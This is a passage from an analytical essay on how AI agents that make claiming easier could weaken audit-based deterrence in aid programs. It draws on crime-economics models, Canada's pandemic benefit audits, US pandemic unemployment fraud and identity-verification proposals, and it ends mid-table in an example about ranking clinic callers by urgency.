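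For example, a program might offer a payment of $1,000, set a penalty of $5,000 for false claims and have an office that can do 10,000 audits. At first, the effort of applying and the reluctance to lie together deter an ineligible person as much as a $450 fee would. An agent that fills in the form and lets its user avoid stating the lie might reduce that to $50.

| Claims | Audit rate | Expected gain from a false claim | Files if c + m = $450? | Files if c + m = $50? |
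|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20% | −$200 | No | No |
| 100,000 | 10% | $400 | No | Yes |
| 400,000 | 2.5% | $850 | Yes | Yes |

With 100,000 claims, the threat of an audit is just strong enough to deter someone who would make a false claim only for a gain of more than $450. With 400,000 claims, the threat is far too weak to deter that person, even though the office works as hard as before and the penalty is the same.

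Solving for a gives the audit rate that deters this person:

a = (B − c − m) / (B + F)

That is about 9 percent when c + m is $450 and about 16 percent when it is $50. For 400,000 claims, the office would need roughly 37,000 audits in the first case and 63,000 in the second. It could instead follow Becker and raise the penalty while still doing 10,000 audits, but when c + m is $50, the penalty for a false $1,000 claim would have to be $37,000.

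### When false claims protect one another

The audit rate and the number of people who file affect each other. Suppose 90,000 eligible people claim, and another 60,000 who don't qualify would each file if they expected to gain more than $450. If none of the 60,000 file, the office audits 11 percent of claims and a false claim is worth $333 on average, so they all stay away. If they all file, the audit rate falls to under 7 percent and a false claim is worth $600, so filing is worthwhile for all of them. The same people and the same office can therefore end up with no false claims or with 40 percent of claims false. Once there are more than about 19,000 false claims, the expected gain exceeds $450 and the rest of the 60,000 have reason to file too.

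Economists who study crime have long known about this feedback. Tabarrok (1997), in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, objected that the standard model treats the chance of punishment as fixed, even though more crime strains the police, courts and prisons, so that a smaller share of offenders is punished. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Mark Kleiman gives the example of a classroom, where the same children with the same teacher may behave well or badly all lesson depending on accidents in the first few minutes.

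Kleiman draws two conclusions from his work with Beau Kilmer that also hold in the example. The first is that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect. If all 60,000 ineligible people are filing, slightly more than 13,750 audits would make filing unprofitable, and once they stop, the usual 10,000 are enough to deter them. The second is that more enforcement can lead to less punishment, because 10,000 random audits catch about 4,000 false claims when all the ineligible people file and none when they have been deterred.

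AI agents can upset the good outcome in two ways. If they reduce c + m to $50, a false claim worth $333 becomes attractive even when nobody else is cheating. If they instead help 30,000 more eligible people apply, genuine claims rise to 120,000 and the audit rate falls to 8.3 percent. A false claim is then worth $500, enough to tempt the people who had been staying away. The extra honest claims make the program safer if the number of false claims stays the same, as in the earlier break-even example, but they also make false claims less risky to file.

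In real programs, false claims would rise more gradually as the audit rate fell, because people differ in how much they mind lying. Some would file a false claim at any audit rate, and others never would. Few claimants know the audit rate, so most would have to guess it from what happened to other people. In a one-time relief program, the money may be gone before anyone learns that few claims were checked. That delay protects the program at first, but it also means a later increase in audits comes too late to deter anyone.

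### An office that can respond

The feedback argument assumes that the office does the same number of audits whatever claimants do. Game theorists have long studied inspectors who adjust to the people they inspect. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), George Tsebelis argued that when police and offenders respond to each other, a higher penalty mainly changes how often the police enforce the law and leaves the amount of crime unchanged.

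The same reasoning applies when claims become easier to file. Suppose each audit costs $300, and the office collects $6,000 in repayment and penalty from each false claim it catches. An audit is worth doing if more than 5 percent of claims are false. The office audits more when the share is above 5 percent, which leads some people to stop filing, and audits less when it is below, which leads some to return. The share settles at 5 percent, with an audit rate that makes an ineligible person indifferent between filing and not filing.

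With 60,000 claims, that takes about 5,500 audits when c + m is $450 and about 9,500 when c + m falls to $50, which is still within the office's capacity of 10,000. Agents have made lying much easier, but the office keeps the share of false claims the same by nearly doubling its audits. With 100,000 claims, however, the office would need almost 16,000 audits, which is more than it can do, so the feedback sets in.

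The strength of this counterargument depends on how quickly an office can expand. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, assume that it can't expand at all in the short run, because audits need trained staff. A tax inspector may intend to audit every return with deductions above $100,000, but if unusually many people claim that much, some will escape audit. Baker and Miceli (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, similarly argue that when budgets are limited, a threat to punish everyone is hard to believe if there are too many people to punish. Over several years the assumption is too strict. Chao Fu and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model of American metropolitan areas in which local governments choose the size of the police force in response to crime. But a disaster program that pays out in six weeks doesn't have years to add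 staff.

The office also has to want to audit. The 5 percent figure was based on the office collecting the full penalty. If it collects no penalty and recovers only half of the wrongly paid $1,000, a $300 audit pays for itself only when at least 60 percent of the claims it checks are false. An office that judges each audit by the money it brings in would then do very few, even with auditors to spare. To justify more, it would have to value deterring future false claims, a benefit that doesn't appear in its accounts.

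### Choosing which claims to audit

Random audits spend most of the auditors' time on honest people. If the office can tell which claims look suspicious, it can deter false ones with far fewer audits. Suppose it receives 400,000 claims, few of them false, and flags the 40,000 that look most doubtful. If it uses all 10,000 of its audits on these, each flagged claim has a 25 percent chance of being audited. If 80 percent of false claims are among those flagged, a false claimant faces a 20 percent chance of an audit, compared with 2.5 percent under random audits. That is above the 16 percent needed when c + m is only $50.

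Bond and Hagerty model this with two people and an authority that can investigate only one of them. The authority sees a noisy signal of what each has done, and its best policy is to investigate whoever looks worse. Suppose the penalty is $1,000. If the signals are fairly accurate, someone who cheats alone might face a 90 percent chance of investigation, an expected penalty of $900. If both cheat, each has a 50 percent chance of investigation, an expected penalty of $500. A person who would gain $700 by cheating therefore stays honest as long as the other does. If the signals become worthless, the expected penalty for cheating alone also falls to $500, so the same person cheats whatever the other does.

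Agents could make the text of a claim less useful for detecting fraud. False claims used to contain mistakes, such as a job title that didn't match the wage or dates that conflicted, but an agent can remove these before filing. Identical wording in 200 applications, once a sign of a fraud ring, could now mean that 200 flood victims used the same chatbot. If only 30 percent of false claims are still flagged, a false claimant's chance of an audit falls from 20 to 7.5 percent. If the flags are no better than chance, it falls to 2.5 percent, the same as with random audits.

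Nobody seems to have measured how far this has gone in any aid program. It should matter least where the signals come from outside the claim. In the Small Business Administration's pandemic loans, for example, the date a firm registered for a tax number was informative however well its owner wrote. Agents could even add a signal if they leave the inconsistencies in honest people's claims but make invented claims too tidy, though a fraudster could ask the agent to include a few mistakes.

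An office can also concentrate its audits without any signal. Kleiman recommended warning potential offenders and then punishing a small group of them quickly and reliably, and *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* proposes this for false insurance claims. If the 400,000 claims come equally from ten counties, the office could announce that it will use all its audits in one county. The audit rate there would be 25 percent, which is enough to deter false claims, and the office could move to the next county once they had fallen. This works only if claimants return, as people on weekly benefits do. It does little to deter false claims for a single grant that everyone applies for in the same month.

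Bond and Hagerty find that when cheating is already widespread, an authority gains by punishing moderate offenses less than severe ones, because some of the worst offenders then commit moderate ones instead. An overwhelmed office would therefore want a lower penalty for overstating a real wage than for inventing a job. When most people are honest, the lower penalty may do more harm by tempting them to exaggerate.

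### Canada's pandemic benefits

Canada tried paying first and checking later on a large scale. In 2020 the Canada Emergency Response Benefit offered $2,000 a month (amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars) to people who had lost work in the pandemic. Applicants confirmed that they met the conditions, and the government told them that the Canada Revenue Agency, the national tax agency, might check this later. About nine million people applied, according to Western Standard's *CRA chasing $5.2 billion in COVID benefit overpayments from 432,000 Canadians*. Later benefits for individuals and a wage subsidy for employers used the same approach.

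In December 2022, Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported on $211 billion of these payments. Her office's *Report 10—Specific COVID-19 Benefits* found that the payments had reached people quickly and prevented a rise in poverty. Statistics Canada put the 2020 poverty rate at 6.4 percent and estimated that it would have been 11.6 percent without the benefits. Hogan accepted that self-attestation had made this speed possible, but she told parliament that it comes "hand in hand with the need to do very rigorous work afterwards" (openparliament.ca, 2022).

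She found that the government had overpaid $4.6 billion to ineligible recipients and that at least another $27.4 billion needed investigation. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Specific COVID-19 Benefits* breaks these totals down. Of the $4.6 billion, $3.1 billion was a lump-sum advance to 1.8 million people, and $1.5 billion went to people who had drawn two benefits for the same period. The $27.4 billion included $8.3 billion for 627,000 people who appeared to have earned less than the required $5,000, and $3.8 billion for people who appeared to have earned too much while on the benefit. The largest part, $15.5 billion, went to employers whose sales tax records didn't show a big enough fall in revenue.

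The lump-sum advance was the government's own doing, and the $27.4 billion covered cases that still needed investigation, so neither total measures false claims. Bob Hamilton, who headed the tax agency, disputed the employers' share in particular. He said that sales tax data were a poor guide to eligibility, and that the agency had audited the riskiest employers first and still allowed 94.2 percent of the money it reviewed. Hogan replied that about two out of three files in the current round of audits had something wrong with them. Both figures can be right if most of the errors were small. Hamilton's figure supports his conclusion only if the agency had correctly identified the riskiest employers, and it had paid employers without collecting the employee data that might have helped it do so.

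The later checks were much less extensive than the plan implied. The agencies had delayed them as the pandemic went on, partly because the government had extended the deadline for the tax returns they needed. For most benefits the law gave them 36 months from payment, or up to 72 if they suspected misrepresentation. Hogan wanted them to check everyone they had identified as possibly ineligible. They refused, saying this would not be cost-effective. Of the more than 550,000 people whose records didn't match what they had received, the employment ministry chose 55,000 to start with. Its deputy minister asked whether it was worth pursuing someone who had earned too little but had taken only one payment.

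That was reasonable as a way of recovering money. But the ministry was weighing the cost of each check against the debt it might collect. The emergency benefit had by then been closed for two years, so checks could no longer deter anyone from claiming it. They might still influence how people behave in the next emergency, but that effect is distant and hard to quantify. People who expect a government to reason this way afterward have less reason to fear a check when they apply.

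By March 2024, the checks had nevertheless identified $17.2 billion in overpayments and ineligible payments, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Commentary on the 2023–2024 Financial Audits*. The commentary warned that the government might still be leaving significant amounts uninvestigated. The $17.2 billion is about 6 percent of the more than $270 billion that Canada spent on direct pandemic support. That percentage is a minimum for improper payments, and it includes honest mistakes and the lump-sum advance.

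Collecting the money has been harder than finding the errors. By summer 2022, people had repaid about $2.3 billion. Morrison reports in *L'ARC affirme qu'on lui doit plus de 10 milliards $ en prestations* that by the end of November 2025, nearly 1.4 million people had repaid about $3.3 billion to the tax agency, which was still owed $10.35 billion. Only the earlier figure includes benefits run by the employment ministry, so recoveries have grown by more than the difference between the two. If the repaid and outstanding amounts make up everything the tax agency has asked for, it had recovered about 24 percent. The share of all wrong payments must be lower, since the agency never identified some of them.

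Most of the rest is unlikely to be repaid. In March 2025, individuals and businesses together owed $13.0 billion, and the government expected to lose $10.5 billion of it, according to the auditor's *Commentary on the 2024–2025 Financial Audits* (2025). A year earlier, it had expected to lose $6.3 billion of $11.4 billion. Over the following twelve months it wrote off $4.5 billion, up from $26 million the year before, according to Global News' *Feds wrote off $4.5B in COVID benefit repayments in 2025* (2026).

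The easiest debts to collect were those that needed no investigation. The employment ministry knew from its own records who had received the lump-sum advance, and wrote to all 1.8 million of them. By February 2023, close to 1.2 million had repaid it or begun to. Disputed debts have gone to court. Castanet's *Canadians fight back as CRA cracks down on pandemic benefit recipients* reports more than 3,500 applications to the Federal Court, of which 100 had succeeded and 820 were still waiting. Applications for review outside immigration have doubled since 2022, and the court says a substantial number of them concern pandemic benefits. Even an office with enough auditors may therefore have to wait for the courts to rule.

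### People who can't be found or can't pay

The deterrence formula assumes that a person who fails an audit returns the payment and pays a penalty. Canada usually charged no penalty. People who received money in error owe neither a fine nor interest, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), though the government investigates suspected fraud. Without a penalty, a false claimant risks only having to return the money. In the $1,000 example, the office would have to audit 55 percent of claims to deter someone whose combined cost of applying and lying is $450, and 95 percent to deter someone whose cost is $50.

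The leniency makes sense because many of the people who owe money thought they qualified. Mike Wetering, a Vancouver musician, received $38,000 and learned about a year and a half after the pandemic began that his business expenses had brought his earlier income below $5,000. A heavier penalty could not have deterred him, because he didn't know his claim was false. It might have kept other self-employed people from applying if they qualified but weren't sure.

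Penalties also deter people less when they have little that can be seized. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. If a false claimant has spent the $1,000 and has only $500 that anyone could seize, the office can recover at most $500. She comes out $500 ahead even if she is caught every time, and raising the penalty from $5,000 to $37,000 makes no difference. Many aid applicants are in this position because aid programs exist to help people who have run out of money. The threat of prison could still deter her, but prison is out of proportion to a $1,000 claim and requires proof that she lied deliberately.

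Governments can instead deduct the debt from later tax refunds and benefits. An Alberta woman who worked part-time and cared for her disabled husband told Castanet that the tax agency had withheld years of refunds and that the couple had twice nearly lost their home (*Alberta couple fighting the CRA after being asked to repay $33K*). She says the online questionnaire had indicated that she was eligible. According to Western Standard, an internal briefing note says the agency has removed low-income people from active collection. Yet a report by the anti-poverty foundation Maytree, summarized in Campaign 2000's *Report Release* (2026), says Canada still pursues its poorest recipients, while the United States, Britain and Australia do not. Both may be accurate, since a computer can withhold a refund without anyone actively pursuing the debt.

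Withholding refunds works only on people who file tax returns under their own names. When a thief claims in someone else's name, an audit may show that the claim was false but lead only to the victim. CityNews' *8 people charged in ‘sophisticated’ CRA identity and cyber fraud scheme* (2026) reports that in May 2026 police charged eight people with breaking into taxpayers' accounts in 2020 and redirecting $364,000 in benefits. The investigation had begun in August 2020, almost six years before the charges.

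If the office finds and collects in full from a share s of the false claimants it audits, and gets nothing from the others, the expected gain from a false claim becomes:

B − as(B + F)

When c + m is $50, audits deter only if the product of a and s reaches about 16 percent. If the office can collect from half of those it catches, it has to audit about 32 percent of claims. If it can collect from fewer than about 16 percent, it would deter nobody even if it audited every claim.

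Smaller payments avoid part of the problem, because the office can refuse the next one without finding or suing anybody. If the cook from the flooded restaurant had invented her job, the three-week limit on unproven claims would cap her gain even if her state recovered nothing.

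## What happens when one filer can pose as many claimants

The three-week limit protects the cook's state only if she can claim just once. Nearly every safeguard discussed so far relies on that condition. If 40 of the 100 households on the heating street don't qualify, the charity can receive at most 40 false claims, no matter how easy claiming becomes or how little people mind lying. If one household can pose as 500, the number of households no longer limits the number of false claims.

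Computer scientists call posing as many participants a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that a computer network can't in practice prevent this unless a central authority vouches for each participant's identity. Governments have such authorities, including the offices that issue passports and Social Security numbers, but programs that pay quickly don't always check with them.

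### How ten people can outnumber thousands

Suppose 90,000 people qualify for a $1,000 payment and all of them claim it. Ten other people are willing to file false claims.

| Claims by each dishonest person | False claims | Share of all claims | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01% | $10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.1% | $1 million |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 18% | $20 million |

At a break-even rate of 14 percent, the office should start checking claims first once the ten people file about 1,465 each. Nobody else has become less honest, so a survey of how willing people are to lie would give no warning.

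Effort, reluctance to lie and fear of an audit do very little to deter a filer who can pose as many claimants. If he is willing to lie at all, the thousandth lie probably bothers him less than the first. Under a limit of $1,000 per person, he can claim up to $1,000 for each name he uses.

The office can recover some of its advantage by linking claims. Suppose it audits 2.5 percent of claims at random, and one person has filed 100. If nothing connects them, the office will catch two or three on average. If they share a bank account, the office has a 92 percent chance of auditing at least one, and it can then check the other 99. The links can be obvious. In a sample of pandemic unemployment payments, one email address was associated with more than 2,000 other payments, according to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*.

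### Pandemic Unemployment Assistance

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which Congress created in March 2020, covered the self-employed and people with a short work history. Applicants certified that one of 11 Covid-related reasons had put them out of work, such as their workplace closing. At first they could also certify their own employment history. This certification made a person eligible for payment immediately, as Lewis pointed out in *The Pandemic Unemployment Assistance Program Needs Proactive Measures to Detect and Prevent*, an early warning from the Labor Department's inspector general.

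The average benefit was $232 a week, and until late July 2020 the federal government added $600 to it. Applicants could also claim for weeks that had already passed, so a single approved claim could be worth thousands of dollars. In July 2020, Maryland blocked about 47,000 fraudulent claims, which the state valued at about $500 million, according to Federal News Network. That is an average of more than $10,000 per claim.

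Congress had practical reasons for relying on applicants' word. Freelancers had no employer who could confirm their claims, and states had only weeks to set up the program. Labor Department officials said launching a new benefit usually takes 30 to 48 months, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), and new unemployment claims had just risen tenfold. The inspector general's office repeatedly questioned the reliance on self-certification. The department replied that the law required only self-certification, not proof of employment, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reports.

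The law didn't originally require an identity check either. Congress added that requirement in reforms it passed in December 2020, according to Weidinger and Simon (2024) in *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context*. Until then, each state decided what to check. GAO later surveyed the states and the District of Columbia, and 48 of the 51 answered.

| Check | States using it in April 2020 | States using it in the peak month |
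|---|---|---|
| Government-issued ID | 35% | 85% |
| Outside identity-verification service | 19% | 79% |
| Match with Social Security records | 52% | 75% |
| Shared database of claims from many states | 48% | 83% |
| Internet address of the applicant | 48% | 88% |
| Data analytics | 44% | 92% |

These figures may overstate the protection, because GAO did not verify the states' answers or find out whether a state that reported a check applied it to every claim.

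Fraud also delayed payments to people who qualified. Washington and Maine froze new applications in 2020 to investigate false ones, and California stopped taking applications for two weeks that September. Simon, a former Labor Department official, told Federal News Network that fraudsters often had a smooth experience and that their claims sometimes kept eligible people from getting benefits. The lack of early checks in these states delayed honest claimants, even though the usual argument for paying first is that it spares them delay.

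The December 2020 law required applicants to document their previous work, confirm every week that Covid was still keeping them from working, and go through an identity check. By then, at least 60 percent of the program's spending had gone out, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Labor Department Report Finds Pandemic Unemployment Program Had a Staggering 36 Percent* (2023) notes that claims fell sharply after the reforms. But the law introduced the document and identity requirements together, and demand for benefits was changing as the economy reopened, so the fall can't show how much either requirement achieved. Some states also didn't apply new checks to people they had already approved. GAO calls this a key lesson, since a thief already receiving weekly payments could keep receiving them.

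### What the 36 percent includes

In August 2023, the Labor Department estimated that 35.9 percent of the program's spending was improper. Overpayments made up 17.0 percent of spending, and another 17.4 percent went to claims whose validity the department could not determine, often because states had not collected or kept the documents. The remaining 1.5 percent were underpayments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics fear Biden revival of pandemic program with high improper payment rate*. The program paid out about $131 billion, so the overpayments came to roughly $22 billion. The department warned in its report that its analysis "should not be considered a fraud estimate."

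Half of the 36 percent is therefore money that may or may not have gone to the right people. For the program's first nine months, states did not have to ask for documents about past work, so reviewers were bound to find many files without them. Choosing self-attestation was partly responsible for the high rate of unverifiable payments, and we can't infer from that rate how many of the statements were false.

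The National Academy of Social Insurance (2025) argues that many payments labeled improper went to the right person in the right amount. Several states, for example, asked for the Covid-related reason on the first application but not every week afterward. A freelancer who had no work for three months might have qualified every week without the paperwork to show it.

The Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information* now gives the program's improper payment rate as 18.53 percent, which matches the combined rate of overpayments and underpayments, excluding payments that could not be verified. The same page gives a rate of 18.71 percent for regular unemployment insurance in fiscal year 2021. By this measure, the program that took people's word did no worse than the one that could check with employers.

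That comparison is probably too favorable. When a thief claims in someone else's name, a reviewer who later asks for documents is unlikely to get them, so some of the worst cases may be among the unverifiable payments. The average also includes months after the rules were tightened. The American Enterprise Institute cites an inspector general's report which found that 42 percent of the money paid in four states during the first six months, including the federal supplement, was paid improperly.

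GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, went to fraud. GAO extrapolated this estimate from a sample of payments. The estimate covers all the unemployment programs together, though GAO found higher fraud rates in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance than in the others. The Labor Department replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and criticized its sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

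Earlier official estimates were lower. In December 2022, GAO estimated the fraud at more than $60 billion, and two months later the inspector general estimated it at more than $76 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* attributes much of the increase to GAO's decision to include an estimate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

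States had identified $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion of that. The identified total is far below GAO's lower estimate of $100 billion, partly because a state has to investigate a case before it can classify it as fraud, and in most identity theft cases there is nobody to question. Even if the true amount were half of GAO's lower estimate, states would have recovered less than 3 percent of it.

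### Stolen names and misstated facts

A claim can be fraudulent because a real person knowingly misstates a fact, such as the date she stopped working (eligibility fraud), or because someone files it in another person's name (identity fraud). Isaacs and Whittaker (2022) use these terms in *Unemployment Insurance*, a report for Congress. None of the national totals divides losses between the two kinds of fraud.

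Most of the partial evidence points to stolen identities. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic* (2024) reviewed 45 fraud cases and found that most involved collusion and identity theft. Investigators tend to pursue large, organized schemes, so these cases don't represent all fraud. The inspector general's auditors found signs of possible fraud in 10.8 percent of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claims, including Social Security numbers that appeared in claims from several states or belonged to dead people. Such signs mostly reveal misuse of an identity, so they would not expose a real freelancer who said she had no clients when she still had plenty.

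Before the pandemic, fraud made up less than 3 percent of improper unemployment payments. One possible reason, Weidinger and Simon suggest, is that a thief needed both the claimant's details and a former employer's corroboration. The corroboration was meant to establish eligibility, but it also made claiming in a stranger's name harder. When Congress dropped this requirement for the self-employed, it also removed a check on identity, which states had to replace during a surge of claims.

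An institution that wants to take people's word about their circumstances therefore needs some other way to confirm who they are. FEMA's $770 payment for serious needs already works this way.

### What identity checks did to unemployment payments

The best evidence on checking identity but not eligibility comes from *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024), a paper presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference. The researchers studied what happened when states required applicants to prove who they were, usually with photos of themselves and their documents or on a video call. States introduced the checks at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had just started with states that had not.

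The researchers used 35 million transactions on about 84,000 debit cards that had each received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits. They couldn't see which claims were fraudulent, so they used a clustering algorithm to sort the cards into five groups with similar patterns. They labeled two groups suspicious because the cards had received unusually large benefits and an unusually large share of the money had been withdrawn in cash. Cards in another group had received large benefits while also receiving wages, which suggests real people who may not have been eligible. The researchers compared 41 states, 23 of which introduced checks between September 2020 and June 2021, over the six months before and after each change.

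After states introduced identity checks, payments to suspicious cards fell by 27 percent and the number of those cards receiving benefits fell by 20 percent. No earlier decline could explain these drops. The results were similar when the researchers grouped the cards using only transactions from before the checks. For ordinary cards, neither payments nor the number of recipients fell significantly.

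They estimate that the checks saved the 23 states $1.8 billion, a figure Leder-Luis later compared with the hassle to applicants. Using them in every state from the start of the pandemic would have saved about $9 billion. Suspicious cards received an estimated $32.7 billion in regular benefits and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, so most of that money would still have gone out. One reason may be that some states checked only new applicants or only one of their programs. The checks' effect grew over time and reached about 40 percent in later months.

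The finding about ordinary cards is encouraging but limited evidence about honest applicants, because the study measured payments rather than how many people gave up during the identity check. A small loss among genuine claimants could be hidden by normal variation in a state's spending. According to a Treasury estimate, most applicants completed the check within ten minutes, but the minority who could not are the people most at risk of losing benefits.

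A more serious problem is that some of the suspicious cards may have belonged to honest people. People who receive benefits on prepaid cards tend to have lower incomes and are more likely to lack a bank account, so they may rely on cash. One who was out of work for a year could easily have resembled a fraudster in the data. If she also lacked a current ID or a smartphone, the check could have cut her off, and the researchers would have counted her lost benefits as part of its success. They do have evidence that their labels capture real fraud, since suspicious cards were more common in areas with more reports of identity theft, and the number receiving benefits followed employment less closely than the number of ordinary cards did. This evidence supports the labels on average but doesn't show how many were wrong.

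The classification could also miss fraud, because the researchers could track cards but not who controlled them. A ring that spread its money over hundreds of cards might have looked like hundreds of ordinary claimants.

The same study gives some idea of how much the looser rules mattered. In four states where the researchers could tell the programs apart, suspicious cards received 20 percent of the money from Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which relied on self-attestation. They also received 13.3 percent of the money from other unemployment benefits, a serious problem even though states could check those claims with employers.

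A large experiment in India found more harm to genuine recipients. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied subsidized food in Jharkhand, where some households had to confirm their identity with a fingerprint or similar check before collecting it. The requirement alone did not reduce losses, but it cut benefits by 10 percent for people who had not previously registered an ID. Shopkeepers were diverting food meant for real households, which a fingerprint check can't prevent. Identity checks are therefore worth their burden only if false or stolen identities are a large part of the problem, as they seem to have been in American unemployment insurance.

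### Invented students in California

California's 116 community colleges admit almost anyone who applies, and many courses are online. Students may receive federal, state or local financial aid, so someone who poses as many students can collect many grants. The colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrollments, according to reports that the Associated Press obtained and analyzed in June 2025. At least $11.1 million in aid stolen that year could not be recovered. Fake students also filled places in classes, which kept real students out.

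The colleges evidently stopped most of the attempts before any money went out, since their unrecovered losses average only about $9 per fraudulent application. But that may still be enough to keep fraudsters applying. Suppose it costs $10 to file a claim under a stolen name, and a successful claim brings in $1,000. Filing is profitable as long as more than 1 in 100 claims succeeds. An office that blocks 95 percent of them greatly reduces its losses, but each attempt still brings in $50 on average, so fraudsters will keep filing and staff will have to keep sorting their claims from real ones.

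In June 2025, the US Department of Education responded by requiring about 125,000 of that summer's first-time applicants for federal student aid to show a government-issued photo ID, in person or on a live video call. The department said it would introduce permanent screening for the fall. In December, it said its measures had prevented more than $1 billion in student-aid fraud that year. Such a figure depends on assumptions about how many blocked applications would otherwise have led to payments, and it leaves out real students who could not complete the check.

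It isn't clear how much of this fraud involves AI. The Associated Press reported that criminals were using chatbots to impersonate students in online classes, but the official counts don't record whether the fraudsters used AI. The problem also predates the current chatbots, since the colleges had found more than 65,000 suspected fake applicants for financial aid in 2021. Language models may have made it easier to keep up the pretense, but nobody has published an estimate of how many more fake students have resulted.

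Pandemic Unemployment Assistance ended in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the official accounts don't attribute its losses to language models. The program therefore shows how much damage bulk filing could do without them.

### Proving that each claimant is one person

The simplest remedy is to limit payments per Social Security number, bank account, address or phone number. This works to the extent that each of these belongs to only one person. A limit per bank account would catch a filer who sends 200 payments to one account, but it could also stop a couple who share one. A limit per address causes trouble for families who have moved in with relatives after a flood. An office can avoid much of this harm by reviewing claims that share a detail instead of refusing them. The limits also have to apply across offices, since a state that sees only its own claims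 can't know that the same Social Security number has appeared in ten other states. In 2020, only 34 of the 53 unemployment agencies used the shared database where they could have found such matches.

Digital identity goes further by letting a person prove who she is once and reuse that proof online. After the pandemic, the Labor Department offered states a government login service, with in-person checks at post offices for people who could not or did not want to verify online. The in-person option matters because the people most likely to fail a check on a phone are often those who most need the money. If someone fails, an office could also make a small first payment while a person reviews her case. The cook might get one week's benefit this way, but a fraudster with 2,000 stolen names might get 2,000 weeks' worth. This works only if a cheaper check has already removed most of the invented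 claimants.

Identity checks that rely on photos and video will also have to keep up with AI that can generate both. The NBER paper's data end in 2021, so we can't tell much from its 27 percent figure about how well the same checks would work now.

A newer proposal, described in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, would let people show that they are real and distinct without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each eligible person only one digital credential. Suppose the cook has one on her phone. When she asks a food bank for a voucher, the phone proves mathematically that she holds a valid credential, without showing which one. The food bank receives a code that is the same whenever she returns but different from the code she shows anywhere else. It can refuse her a second voucher without learning her name,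 and nobody can use the codes to track her from one service to another.

Anonymous credentials suit a food bank better than an unemployment office, which has to know a claimant's name to look up her wages and pay her. Someone would still have to check people before issuing credentials, so people without documents could be left out again. People who already have credentials could lend or sell them. If a credential rents for $100 and the aid payment is $1,000, renting one is still profitable. But a fraudster would have to find a willing person for each claim, which is slower than inventing names, and each of those people could later report him. A person who can get credentials from several issuers could also pose as several people unless the institution accepts only one issuer or the issuers compare their records.

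### Letting agents file without letting them invent claimants

If an institution blocked all automated claims to prevent bulk filing, it would also block the agent that helps a blind applicant with an unlabeled form, translates the questions for someone who reads little English, or notices that the cook has two days left to send her documents. The ban would easily exclude an honest service that identifies its software as an agent, but it would be hardest to enforce against bulk filers, who have the most reason to make their software look human.

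Some existing fraud checks could have this effect by accident. States watch for many applications from one internet address because they can indicate a fraud ring. A public library or homeless shelter produces the same pattern, and so would a company whose agent files claims for thousands of people from its own computers. As more people use such agents, the check will flag more honest claims unless the office can tell whom each agent represents.

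In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues propose a way to do that by extending the technology that lets people sign in to one website through another. The agent would present proof of who its user is, information about itself, and a digital record of what the user has allowed it to do. The cook could sign in to the unemployment office and authorize an agent to file one application and read the replies until the end of the year, and she could withdraw that permission at any time. The office would then count claims per claimant, however many came from the same software, so an agent could file for 10,000 people but only once for each.

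This resembles the authorized representative in food-stamp rules, except that a computer can check the agent's authority when the claim arrives. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, the office would also know which claims to review. But neither the permission nor the record proves that the claimant read the form. The method also can't be more reliable than the identity check behind it, because a thief who controls someone's login could authorize an agent as easily as the owner could.

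Even a perfect identity check would not catch a real person who exaggerates. The NBER paper offers some evidence of this. After states introduced identity checks, payments did not fall significantly for cards that received both wages and large unemployment benefits at once. Many of the cardholders may have been ineligible, but they had presumably claimed under their own names.

The cook would also pass if she had left the restaurant in the spring and claimed she lost her job because of the flood. The Mexican families who hid their cars would pass too. On the heating street, a perfect check would limit the charity to 40 false claims. But if people gave their agents a goal and were as dishonest as the players in the die-roll experiment, 34 of those 40 households would still claim, and all 34 could show valid ID.

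## Ranking people by the urgency they report

Exaggeration can harm other claimants when an institution ranks people instead of asking a yes-or-no question. If a heating charity pays everyone who qualifies, a false claim costs it $300 and the other households still get their money. But if an ambulance service has only two free crews, one caller's exaggeration can leave another waiting.

### How one person's exaggeration moves others down

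Suppose five people call a clinic that can see two of them today. A doctor who examined them would score their urgency out of 10 as 9 for Ana, 7 for Ben, 6 for Carla, 4 for Dev and 3 for Ella. The clinic, however, must score them from their descriptions alone. If everyone describes their symptoms accurately, Ana and Ben get the appointments.

Now suppose Carla and Dev use AI agents whose wording adds four points to their scores, on a scale that stops at 10. Carla scores 10 and Dev scores 8. The places go to Carla and Ana, and Ben loses out although neither his condition nor his account of it has changed.

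| Caller | True urgency | Score if Carla and Dev use agents | Score if Ben, Carla and Dev use agents | Score if everyone uses an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
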